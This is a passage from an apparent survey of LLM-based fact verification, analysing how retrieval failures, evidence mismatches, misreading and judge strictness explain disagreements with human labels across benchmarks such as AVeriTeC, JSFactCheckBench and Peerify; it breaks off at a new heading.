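The standard way to measure how poor retrieval affects verification is to keep the judging model fixed and vary the evidence it reads. Usmanova and colleagues did this on the datasets SciFact, ClimateCheck, ClimateFEVER and AVeriTeC. ClimateFEVER pairs claims about the climate with Wikipedia sentences. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023, *AVERITEC*) built AVeriTeC from 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated.

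Usmanova and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) on claims presented alone, with retrieved passages, and with gold evidence. They then repeated the experiment with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. The table shows the accuracies.

| Dataset and judging model | Claim alone | Retrieved passages | Gold evidence |
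|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, Llama 8B | 31.0% | 52.6% | about 69% |
| AVeriTeC, Llama 70B | 64.0% | 70.8% | about 85% |
| AVeriTeC, Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.0% | 38.1% | 87.3% |
| SciFact, Llama 8B | 46.0% | 46.3% | about 65% |
| SciFact, Llama 70B | 47.0% | 47.3% | about 65% |
| ClimateCheck, Llama 8B | 52.6% | 28.2% | about 42% |
| ClimateCheck, Llama 70B | 53.9% | 34.5% | about 50% |
| ClimateCheck, Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.1% | 60.0% | 70.9% |
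| ClimateFEVER, Llama 8B | 39.0% | 42.9% | about 63% |
| ClimateFEVER, Llama 70B | 24.0% | 44.2% | about 66% |

For the Llama models, the paper reports only the gain in accuracy from using gold evidence, which is between 14 and 22 points. The last column adds that gain to the accuracy with retrieved passages. These sums are approximate because the gains are relative to TF-IDF retrieval, while the accuracies come from BM25.

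On AVeriTeC, Claude matched the annotators' label on 51 of the 63 claims with no evidence, 24 with retrieved passages and 55 with gold evidence. Usmanova and colleagues argue that the gap of 49 percentage points between gold and retrieved evidence can't come from the model's reasoning, since the model is the same, and conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model.

### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

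That conclusion fits Claude's results on AVeriTeC well, since gold evidence reduced the errors from 39 to 8. It fits the Llama models less well, because more than half of the errors remain with gold evidence in all eight Llama rows. On SciFact, gold evidence corrects 18 or 19 points of error and leaves about 35. On ClimateCheck, both Llama models do worse with gold evidence than with no evidence, partly because the wording of the posts gives clues to the label. A simple classifier that uses only the words of the post reaches 60.2%, well above either Llama model in any condition.

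Gold evidence is also better than anything a search could return. In AVeriTeC, it consists of questions and answers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that an annotator read the published fact-check, broke its reasoning down into questions, and answered them from web sources. A second annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the claim was dropped if they still differed. Each remaining claim therefore has evidence from which one reader has already reached the label. As Pavlíček and colleagues point out, an annotator's answer can even restate the fact-checker's conclusion. A perfect search engine would return the web pages behind those answers, and the judging model would still have to work out what they imply. The gold-evidence score therefore reflects some of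 the annotators' reasoning as well as better retrieval.

The claim-only score, 81% accuracy without evidence, is a poor guide to how well Claude Opus 4.8 would do on recent claims. The claims in the original AVeriTeC dataset date from December 2021 or earlier, so the fact-checks had been online for years before the model appeared. Its training data may have included many of them, and it may have memorized the verdicts. Guessing also helps, since 62% of the claims in the original test set are labeled Refuted. A fairer test would use claims that postdate the model's training, but Usmanova and colleagues did not run one.

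The fall from 81.0% to 38.1% is also ambiguous. The prompts that Usmanova and colleagues print for the Llama models define Not Enough Information as the verdict for insufficient evidence. If Claude received similar instructions and three irrelevant passages, Not Enough Information was the correct verdict on that evidence, even though it counts as an error when the label is Refuted. The paper does not break down Claude's wrong verdicts, so they could be sensible abstentions or cases where a bad passage led the model to the opposite answer. Both would call for better retrieval, but opposite answers would also suggest that the model relies too heavily on its passages.

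A model that went strictly by the evidence would answer Not Enough Information to every claim in the claim-only condition, and would match about 6% of the labels in AVeriTeC's original test set. Claude clearly did not do this. It seems to have answered from memory when it had no passages and to have relied much more on the passages when it had some. If so, the first two columns differ in how Claude did the task as well as in the quality of the evidence.

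The samples are small, but the gap between retrieved passages and gold evidence on AVeriTeC is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's 95% interval there is 27% to 50% with retrieved passages and 77% to 93% with gold evidence. The difference between gold evidence and no evidence is only four claims, which could be due to chance. On ClimateCheck, gold evidence led to six more correct verdicts than retrieved passages did. That gain would be significant at the usual 5% level only if gold evidence made none of the previously correct verdicts wrong.

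#### Losing the gold evidence without losing the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues recorded which gold passages reached the judging model, so their study provides a separate check. Moving from the tiny stores to the full collections lowered accuracy by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. On its own, this looks like Usmanova and colleagues' result.

The two Wikipedia datasets have 128 claims with gold evidence. The model received all the gold evidence for 127 of them when the search covered only the tiny stores and for 109 when it covered all of Wikipedia, but it gave the right verdict on 101 of the 128 in both cases. Either other Wikipedia passages also settled the claims, or the model could judge them from its training. Nearly all of the accuracy lost by searching all of Wikipedia came from claims labeled Not Enough Information, which have no gold evidence to find. So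 a missing gold passage does not prove that retrieval caused an error, and the share of gold evidence a search finds can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the verdicts.

AVeriTeC's full collection for each claim consists of archived web pages. For 39 claims, it included every page the annotators cited. Switching to the full collection reduced the number of correct verdicts on these claims from 26 to 13. The model received passages from all the cited pages for only six of the 39. Retrieval failure plausibly caused much of the drop, but the switch also replaced the annotators' neat answers with raw web text, which is harder to interpret, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

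Together, the experiments support a narrower conclusion than Usmanova and colleagues draw. Poor retrieval greatly reduces accuracy when a verifier has to search web pages or a large scientific collection, but there is only weak evidence that it causes most errors on FEVER's short claims about Wikipedia.

### Searching again

Many recent verifiers let the model search again for evidence that the first search may have missed. The model reads the first results and gives a verdict if they are enough, or writes a new query if they aren't. Cao and colleagues have the model alternate between reasoning and searching. They also store evidence from earlier claims, which the model can look up using the names in a new claim. *AgentKGV* (2026), which checks the entries of knowledge graphs (databases of facts in the form subject, relation, object), rewrites each query based on the last results and keeps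 a running summary of earlier searches to avoid repeating them.

Xie and colleagues found that their models kept writing nearly identical queries, even when told to look for something new. They then stopped the search whenever two consecutive queries or sets of results were almost the same. On 631 claims, this cut the cost of searching from 44 to 29 cents, and F1 on false claims went from 0.67 to 0.68, so the skipped searches had evidently contributed very little. Adding a prompt that asked for more varied queries did not help, and F1 fell slightly to 0.65.

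Usmanova and colleagues tested a second round of search with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same claims as before. Accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 38.1% to 47.6%, a net gain of six claims, but accuracy on ClimateCheck fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, a net loss of two. The AVeriTeC gain may be due to the extra passages rather than the second search itself, because the second round supplied eight passages and the one-shot version had three.

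The model also triggered a second search on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims. At least 17 of its 33 wrong verdicts were therefore on claims where it used only the first results. The option to search again doesn't help if a verifier fails to detect that its evidence is inadequate. Such failures may be a particular problem with pages about the wrong entity, given the high confidence of Dixit and Pandey's system in those cases.

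The largest comparison is again by Pavlíček and colleagues. Besides a single search, they tested three procedures on the full collections:

- A *gate* asks the model after each search whether the passages are enough and what is missing, for up to three rounds.
- A *question list* has the model write up to three questions about the claim, search for each, and follow up on those that remain open.
- A *tool agent* chooses its own searches, decides which passages to read and selects the final set.

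| Procedure | Model calls per claim | All gold evidence in the prompt (128 Wikipedia claims) | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | about 1 | 109 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Gate | 2.3 to 2.7 | 110 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Question list | about 4.6 | 112 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Tool agent | 7.7 to 10.9 | 85 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

The single search missed some of the gold evidence for 19 of the Wikipedia claims, and the gate and the question list found very little of what it missed. The tool agent did worse than the single search at retrieving gold evidence. It found all the gold evidence for 98 claims while searching, but kept all of it in its final selection for only 85. More than a third of its 293 investigations hit the step limit, and another 71 ended because it repeated an action.

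Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single search a second time, the judging model received identical input for 292 of the 293 claims and still changed its verdict on 32. Accuracy moved to 66.0%, 51.6% and 38.0%. In a later run on a more stable server, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, which suggests a small benefit. The tool agent's lead on AVeriTeC has not been tested on further claims. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search, and used almost nine times as many model calls.

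Longer searching changed the mix of verdicts. On the 714 new claims, the tool agent was right about more of those labeled Not Enough Information (90 of 238, against 67 for the single search) but fewer of the others (297 of 476, against 331). On a dataset with a larger share of Not Enough Information claims, the agent could have scored higher than the single search without finding any more evidence.

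The strength of the first search may explain why a second round helped Claude on AVeriTeC but did little here. Usmanova and colleagues started from three TF-IDF passages, whereas Pavlíček and colleagues started from hybrid retrieval with a reranker and up to eight passages. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) reports the same pattern in a related task, matching evidence to taxonomy entries. Repeated search improved on a weak single attempt. After a strong first round, up to three more rounds replaced 13.8% of the top 50 results, but the share of all correct entries that appeared in the top 50 barely changed, going from 55.0% to 54.4%.

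Better queries might help more than additional ones. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 AVeriTeC claims and found that Google searches based on the claim and on machine-written questions returned useful evidence for nine. Searching with the annotators' questions would have raised the number to 16. That figure is optimistic because the annotators had read the fact-check and knew what to ask, but it suggests that an ordinary search engine could have found much of the evidence.

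A good follow-up query could help with three of the four kinds of failure. It can use the source's vocabulary, add a detail that rules out a namesake, or look up "Alder" once the model has read where Mira was born. It can't do much for claims of absence, because even a hundred searches that fail to find an actor in a film don't prove that the actor wasn't in it. For those claims the model needs the whole page. The weak results for repeated search may also be partly due to the models. Pavlíček and colleagues used the same 9-billion-parameter model as judge and agent, and a stronger one might write better queries and keep more of what it finds.

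## Humans and verifiers judging from different evidence

An annotator and a verifier sometimes disagree because they read different evidence. One may have searched the whole web and the other only Wikipedia, or one may have read a page last year and the other an updated version today. In an *evidence mismatch* like this, unlike in a retrieval failure, each verdict can be correct for the evidence behind it, and a better search of the verifier's own source won't make the verdicts agree.

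### The permitted source

A verifier with access to the whole web could correctly accept the claim about Hibo Wardere's memoir, even though annotators restricted to Wikipedia were right to label it Not-supported.

Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that annotators had labeled unsupported by Wikipedia and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 26%. About a third of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were unsupported. If a tenth of those have support elsewhere, a flawless verifier that searches the web would disagree with about 3% of the human labels. The real figure is probably lower, because all 30 claims were about people classed as rare or very rare, whom Wikipedia covers thinly.

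The verifier can also have the narrower source, as in FActScore, where only the annotators could look beyond the subject's page. For example, the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul* is supported by the newspaper's page but not by his. An annotator who opened the newspaper's page would label the claim Supported, while a verifier limited to Arbore's page would be right to reject it on that evidence. The actual annotator missed the newspaper's page and chose Not-supported, so a verifier that rejected the claim would match an incorrect label.

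Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, fixed the permitted sources in advance. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, has 1,913 Japanese claims taken from 170 language-model answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. For each claim, the researchers ran a web search, took the top 30 results, and kept up to ten that came from a list of 1,397 approved domains, which included government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. Three professional annotators then judged the claim from those pages.

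Annotators labeled 559 claims Not Enough Information, although only two claims in the benchmark had no page to read. The label means that the selected pages did not settle the claim. The search had excluded all PDFs because long documents would have cost too much to annotate. A verifier that finds the answer in a PDF would therefore be right to disagree with the label.

### The date

A verdict can depend on the date because the fact itself changes, as when a company replaces its chief executive. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. They asked which document specified a topic on a given date, so an answer citing the old standard was correct only for dates before the replacement. In a pilot, one open model rejected almost every answer citing an old standard, whatever the date, but the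 four judges in the main test rarely made this mistake.

Those four judges had more trouble with an incomplete record. Shah and colleagues took the correct answers from the publisher's full index of replacements, then gave the judges a copy with half the entries missing. For each of the 24 missing entries, the copy listed the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 outdated citations when it had only the titles, dates and abstracts of the two documents, but only one when it also had the incomplete record. The other three judges also caught fewer with the record. When warned that the record was incomplete, all but the smallest judge, Gemma 4 26B, caught most of the citations that the record had made them miss, but the warning also brought back some false alarms.

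In other cases, the evidence changes while the fact stays the same. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the idea began to attract serious attention.

Lu and Setiawan measured how much evidence dated after the claim affects accuracy on AVeriTeC. They had Qwen3-14B judge 2,513 claims with the labels Supported or Refuted. It judged each claim once with the five most relevant of the annotators' answers, regardless of date, and once with only those from pages dated no later than the claim. Accuracy was 84.4% without the date limit and 78.2% with it, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding.

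Most of this gap comes from claims left with no evidence. For 1,361 claims, Lu and Setiawan could not date any of the evidence to before the claim, so the date limit removed all of it. The gap was 9.0 points on these claims and 3.1 points on the other 1,152. Even the 3.1 points may overstate the effect of hindsight, because the date limit also removed pages whose date was unknown. Among the 2,232 answers with a reliable date, 419 (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim.

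Lu and Setiawan describe the 6.3 points as inflation because nobody checking a claim when it appeared could have read the later pages. That is reasonable if the verifier is meant to work on new claims. But the annotators used those pages to reach their labels, so under the date limit the model and the annotators judge from different evidence. In some of the extra disagreements, the model may have judged the earlier evidence correctly.

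Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the annotators' search to pages from before the claim. They call the guarantee approximate. When annotators could not find the claim's date, they used the date of the published fact-check, which can be several days later, and Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) applies a similar date filter to its searches for QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of the evidence in QuanTemp++ postdated the claim, and that removing it changed accuracy by 0.05 points.

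JSFactCheckBench gives every label a reference date, which is the day Niwa and colleagues collected the evidence unless the claim specifies a time. They tested six models on the 1,738 claims with one of the three usual labels, varying the input. The table shows some of the macro-F1 scores.

| Model | Cited passage | Passage and date | Passage, date, question and full answer | Cited page and date | Up to ten pages and date |
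|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.691 | 0.684 | 0.350 | 0.582 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.695 | 0.666 | 0.352 | 0.654 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.370 | 0.675 | 0.618 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.334 | 0.664 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.750 | 0.726 | 0.707 |

Stating the date made little difference. With the cited passage, three models improved slightly and three got slightly worse. Across all conditions, the largest change was 0.063, and three of the six models showed no significant change. One likely reason is that Niwa and colleagues collected the pages on the reference date, so the pages described the situation on that day. Also, the answers to more than half of the 85 questions don't change over time. Stating the date might matter much more if the model had newer pages than the annotators.

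### The surrounding text

Annotators often see the text a claim came from, while the judging model is given only the claim. FActScore's annotators read each claim beneath the sentence it came from, and JSFactCheckBench's annotators read the question and the whole answer. An obvious remedy is to give the model the same text.

In JSFactCheckBench, adding the question and full answer made agreement worse. The four smaller open models fell to between 0.33 and 0.37, not far above the 0.313 expected from random guessing, and began to accept almost every claim. LLM-jp-4 went from labeling 54% of claims Supported to 93%, although it was instructed not to treat the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 lost 0.062 and Sonnet 5 only 0.011. The extra text added little here because a language model had already rewritten the claims to make sense alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether context helps with claims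 that need it.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, gave a similar result. It combines seven datasets in which people judged whether cited evidence supports a claim. Adding the question or the full response to the prompt did not improve GPT-3.5's score. The model sometimes wrongly rejected a supported claim because the evidence did not answer the question.

These results make it harder to interpret a test that gives both sides the same evidence and checks whether they still disagree. If LLM-jp-4 changes its verdict to Supported after reading the full answer, missing context may not have caused the original disagreement, because the model accepts nearly every claim when it has the full answer. A useful control is to add the same text to claims on which the two sides already agreed and count how many of those verdicts change.

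### The amount read

Human annotators and verifiers can judge from different amounts of the same page. In AttributionBench, the evidence is usually an excerpt that annotators copied from a web page because they thought it was useful. The annotators had seen the rest of the page, which the model was not given.

Li and colleagues coded 321 errors made by GPT-3.5 and attributed 86 of them (26.8%) to this difference in access. In 50 of the 86, the excerpt was ambiguous or needed more information. In the other 36, the human label seemed wrong for the excerpt, although the full page might have justified it. They attributed another 212 errors (66.0%) to the model overlooking details or failing to make an inference. They warn that the 26.8% is not the share of labels that are wrong. It also isn't the share of all GPT-3.5's errors, because they coded every error from the three smaller datasets but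 only 50 from each of the four larger ones, half of them wrong acceptances and half wrong rejections.

The two examples Li and colleagues print for these categories are not very convincing. One is the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The excerpt has the season in its title and says that "Pickler" and her partner won. The annotators rejected the claim, and Li and colleagues consider the surname ambiguous, but accepting the claim seems at least as reasonable.

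The other claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. Li and colleagues write that the excerpt can't support this. But the excerpt says that by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier", which means 2002. GPT-3.5 put the year at 1994, so this looks more like a misreading than a lack of information. These two examples show that the count depends on the coder's judgment, though they don't discredit the other 84.

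A stronger test changes the amount of text and keeps the model the same. Godbole and Jia (2025) did this in *Verify with Caution* with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model built to check claims against documents. They gave it either a whole document or separate pieces of about 500 tokens, and counted a claim as supported if any piece supported it. When the model read long documents in pieces, it accepted claims 6% less often. It rejected more unsupported claims, but also more supported ones.

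The effect was strongest when the words of a claim were spread across several pieces. On eight of eleven datasets, reading the evidence in pieces changed more than 10% of verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. The opposite change stayed below 5% on every dataset. For claims whose evidence is scattered over a page, this supports Li and colleagues' explanation, though Godbole and Jia did not retest the AttributionBench errors.

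In JSFactCheckBench, more text had the opposite effect. All six models matched the labels less well when given up to 6,000 characters of the cited page instead of the passage the annotators had quoted. The two results are compatible because more text helps when an excerpt omits something the claim depends on, but when the excerpt already settles the claim, the rest of the page mostly gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

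The last column of the table tests whether a model can choose the right source. Each model received up to ten pages, cut to 600 characters apiece, which came to about as much text as the single page. Niwa and colleagues made sure that the extract from the cited page contained the annotators' passage, so retrieval could not fail. The open models lost a further 0.03 to 0.08, and the two commercial models lost no more than 0.02.

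Niwa and colleagues report that, in prompts without the date, the gap between the best and worst models triples from 0.08 to 0.25 when the models have to choose a source. In prompts with the date, the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.19. Much of the difference between the two sets of figures comes from Llama-3.1-Swallow.

People can sometimes see text that an automated verifier cannot. In a check of automated judges on 15 web-search tasks, *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reports four cases where the important text was in a collapsed section of a web page. A person can open the section with a click, but the automated retrieval could not reach the text.

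Human annotators and automated verifiers can disagree even when they judge the same text. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), human judges and GPT-4o assessed whether cited passages supported sentences. A second person then reassessed a random sample of their disagreements using the same passages. The original judges had labeled 47% of these sentences "no support", GPT-4o had labeled about half "partial support", and the second person labeled half "full support".

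### When one annotator finds evidence and two do not

Annotators working on the same claim can also read different amounts. In JSFactCheckBench, they read the pages in order and stopped once they could decide. Niwa and colleagues then merged the three annotators' verdicts with a rule that gives Supported and Refuted priority over Not Enough Information. If one annotator answers Supported and two answer Not Enough Information, the label is Supported. A majority vote applies only when Supported and Refuted conflict.

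The rule exists because a Supported or Refuted verdict normally comes with a passage, which the other annotators may have missed. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a 20% chance of missing the deciding passage. Under this rule, the label wrongly becomes Not Enough Information only if all three miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time. With a majority vote, it would happen 10.4% of the time.

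The rule has the opposite effect on claims that the pages don't settle. One annotator who sees support is enough to make the label Supported, so if each of the three has a 5% chance of wrongly seeing it, the label will wrongly be Supported 14.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% under a majority vote. Overall, the rule leaves fewer claims labeled Not Enough Information. When one annotator's mistake decides the label, a model that answers Not Enough Information is counted as wrong even if the other two annotators agreed with it.

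Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, and all the labels matched on 94% of them. This suggests that the annotators read the passages consistently. It is weaker support for the merging rule, because the new annotators were given the passage behind the original judgment and did not have to find it. Annotators recorded no such passage when they chose Not Enough Information.

Another rule covers claims that something has not happened, such as that Japan's weather agency has not announced extreme heat for April 2024. If none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, annotators chose Supported and gave no link. The models' prompt says Supported means that evidence shows the statement is correct. A model that applies this definition strictly could answer Not Enough Information and disagree with the annotators without misreading anything.

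### What a benchmark needs to record

To tell a mismatch from an error, a coder has to be able to reconstruct what each side saw. This requires a record of:

- The permitted source, with a saved copy. Schlichtkrull and colleagues archived every page their annotators cited.
- The date on which the label is meant to hold, and the publication date of each page. AVeriTeC has dates for the claims but not for the pages, so Lu and Setiawan had to recover those themselves, and more than half of the answers still have no reliable date.
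- Everything the annotator could see besides the evidence, including the question, the full answer and any claims judged earlier.
- The passage behind the label, and the pages that did not settle the claim. JSFactCheckBench's annotation form has a separate field for links of the second kind.
- Each annotator's own verdict, along with the rule for merging them.
- The exact text that the judging model received. If this includes excerpts, it helps to check them against their source, as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* does with a separate error label for excerpts that the full document does not support.

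## Misreading and strictness in the verifier

An annotator and a judging model can still disagree when both have the same evidence. If the deciding passage was in the prompt and the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, the cause is a *misreading*. If the model understood the passage but required a closer match to the claim than the annotator did, the cause is *strictness*.

Misreading and strictness can produce the same verdict. In the earlier example, the claim is that Ilse Marek was the orchestra's principal cellist in 2004, and the passage says that she led the cello section from 2002 to 2005. A model might answer Not Supported because it misreads the passage and places Jonas Reth in the post in 2004, or because it reads the passage correctly but applies a high standard and rejects the claim because the word "principal" never appears.

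The model's explanation usually suggests which of the two happened, but Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that an explanation can omit what determined the answer. Rewording the claim as "Marek led the cello section in 2004" provides a second check. A strict model should accept this version, while a model that places Reth in the post should still reject it.

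### How models misread

A model can misread a passage because of the other text in its prompt. Such distraction accounted for 17% of the 30 errors that Min and colleagues coded. *Peerify* allows a larger comparison. Besides claims from peer reviews, the benchmark has 500 claims that a language model extracted from 100 machine-learning papers, so the correct label for all of them is Supported. Five judging models checked these claims against different amounts of text from the same paper. The table shows how often they answered Supported. The last column leaves out papers that were too long for a model.

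| Judging model | Gold paragraph alone | Ten retrieved passages | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.8% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.8% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 81.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 75.3% |

Every model scored 6 to 25 points lower with the whole paper than with the gold paragraph alone. Retrieval can't explain this drop, since the whole paper includes the gold paragraph. Distraction probably explains much of it, but a longer text also contains more qualifications that a strict model can count against a claim.

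True text can also distract judges. In Shah and colleagues' test of internet standards, the incomplete record misled judges by listing old standards as still in force. When the record instead said only "no replacement recorded", which was true, the judges still caught fewer replacements than they did without a record.

The judges passed most of the missed citations without comment, and for one judge the reply format was partly responsible. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, so it could apparently already detect many of the conflicts it had let pass. The other three judges rarely or never used the option.

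Associations learned in training can also override the text. In an example from Min and colleagues, their smaller judging model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, accepted the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" both with and without retrieved passages. A sentence on his Wikipedia page calls him "a Canadian architect". Min and colleagues attribute the mistake to a strong association between the name and the nationality. They quote the Wikipedia sentence as the evidence behind a second method that got the claim right, but they don't print the passages that the judging model received. The case is a misreading only if those passages included the sentence, which seems likely.

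The second method scores each word of the claim against Wikipedia text, so it depends less on what the judging model memorized in training. Counting a claim as Supported only when both methods agreed raised F1 on unsupported claims by 2 to 9 points for the LLaMA model but lowered it by 1 to 5 points for ChatGPT. Min and colleagues infer that ChatGPT was less prone to errors from memorized information or distracting passages.

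Pavlíček and colleagues measured how often models reach a verdict without relevant evidence. They gave judging models the passages for other claims instead of those for the claim being judged. The models should have declined, but they gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of these verdicts may have been true, since a model can know the answer from training, but the passages did not justify them. Declining was easy in this test because the passages were mostly about something else. In the earlier experiment with all of Wikipedia, where the passages were usually on the right subject, the model gave a definite verdict far more often on claims labeled Not Enough Information.

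Some misreadings occur because the model has to combine facts. For example, checking the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France requires combining passages about the founder, her birthplace and its country. Once all three passages are in the prompt, the result depends on how well the model reads them. Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck 7B, a small model trained for verification, with OpenAI's o1. MiniCheck scored notably lower on HoVer and CoverBench, two datasets whose claims require several steps of reasoning. Every claim came with its document, so search could not have caused the difference. Training a small model on artificial examples of multi-step reasoning improved its scores on these datasets without lowering them on the others.

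Numbers, dates and qualifiers are another source of error. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects passages that support a careful claim but not a slightly stronger one. One passage says Ebola's reproduction number "typically sits around 1.5 to 2.0", while the stronger claim says it is 2.0. Another says New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019, while the stronger claim says it currently has nine. A third reports a drug trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, and the stronger claim drops the restriction to children. A judging model that accepts the stronger claims may have missed the qualifier, or it may have detected the qualifier but treated the claim as close enough.

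Finally, a model can confuse a passage that contradicts a claim with one that merely gives different information. Min and colleagues found a clear example when they tested a method that turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it from the passages, and compared that answer with the one in the claim. For the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question was "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and the model answered "Vice President". Both are correct, but the program rejected the claim because the answers differed. Asking the model "True or False?" about each claim worked better for the biographies from all three systems.

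Sometimes the instructions make two labels hard to tell apart. The *Peerify* prompt assigns Not Supported to content that is "demonstrably absent" from the paper, and Not Determined to claims for which the paper contains neither evidence nor a contradicting statement. A claim about an experiment that the paper never mentions could fit either definition. Confusing these two labels is therefore weaker evidence of misreading than accepting a claim that the passage contradicts.

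### Strictness as a threshold

Suppose a judging model gives each claim a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well the passage supports it, and answers Supported if *s* is at least a threshold *t*. A misreading is a wrong value of *s*. The model is strict if its *t* is higher than the annotator's, and lenient if it is lower. Raising *t* reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections.

Some judges do produce such a score. Godbole and Jia used a threshold of 0.5 when they compared five judges on fourteen sets of claims. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to expert-written questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse rates, so the two judges had the same average. Bespoke-MiniCheck would be the better choice on this dataset for someone who mainly wants to catch unsupported claims, but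 the average doesn't show this.

Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual claims as well. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck were the two best judges, with average scores of 76.2% and 77.4%. Yet on five of the fourteen sets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. A difference in threshold alone could explain this if one judge rejected many more claims than the other, but there is also evidence that a claim's wording affects its score.

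Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their two-word sequences also appear in the document. The judges tended to accept unsupported claims that copied the document's wording, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased heavily. The same judge can make both errors, and no single threshold would correct both.

Pavlíček and colleagues found that larger models declined to decide far more often than smaller ones, yet were no more accurate when they did decide. They tested the models on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, each with its annotated evidence mixed with passages for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters matched 186 of the human labels, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family matched 156, even though the sample contained extra claims labeled Not Enough Information, for which declining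 is correct. The larger models' additional caution therefore seems to have been poorly targeted. A higher threshold alone doesn't explain this, because it should make a judge decline the doubtful cases and so be more reliable when it does reach a verdict.

### Peerify's 150 errors

The largest hand-coded count of strict verdicts comes from *Peerify* (September 2026). Its researchers took 30 errors from each of the five judging models, all on the 500 claims extracted from papers and all with retrieved passages. They read each error alongside the passages and sorted the 150 into three categories:

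- Overly strict: 83 (55.3%). The model had the right passage and recognized the substance of the claim, but answered Partially Supported because a detail such as an exact count or a reference to an appendix was not repeated word for word.
- Retrieval miss: 54 (36.0%). The supporting passage was not among the ten in the prompt.
- Malformed output: 13 (8.7%). The software could not read a label from the reply.

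If these were a random sample, the 95% interval for strictness would run from about 47% to 63%. But the sample gives every model the same weight, even though some models made more errors than others. With one retrieval method, the number of errors ranged from 48 for o4-mini to 93 for Qwen3-8B. The paper doesn't give separate counts for each model or mention a second coder for these errors.

The researchers report that the three categories covered every case, though none of them is for misreading. This is a little surprising given the two examples they print from GPT-5-mini. In one, the claim gives a score of exactly 44.91%, and the model answered Not Determined because it did not confirm the figure. If the figure was in the passages, the model seems to have misread them. If it wasn't, the evidence was incomplete and Not Determined was correct. In the other, the claim describes several compression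 techniques tested under five settings, and the model treated the list as incomplete. That could be strictness or a failure to combine facts from different parts of the evidence.

Some of the 83 strict verdicts may be retrieval failures in which one detail was missing. The human coders knew that the whole paper supported the claim, but the model had only ten passages. The prompt defines Supported as evidence that "fully substantiates the claim" and Partially Supported as evidence for an incomplete version of it, so a model that found everything except the exact count in those passages could reasonably choose Partially Supported.

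The results with gold paragraphs provide a rough check on the 55% figure. Supplying only the gold paragraph reduced o4-mini's errors from 48 to 6. If a fixed high standard had caused 55% of the 48, about 26 should have remained, so most of this model's errors seem to have depended on which passages were in the prompt. Strictness explains Claude Haiku 4.5's errors much better, since they fell only from 78 to 70. The overall 55% probably combines strict models with models that mainly lacked a detail.

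Every claim in this set was Supported by construction, so the errors could not include wrong acceptances. A program that always answers Supported would have scored 100%. The 83 cases therefore show that judges sometimes give strict verdicts, but not whether they are too strict more often than too lenient.

### Accepting too much

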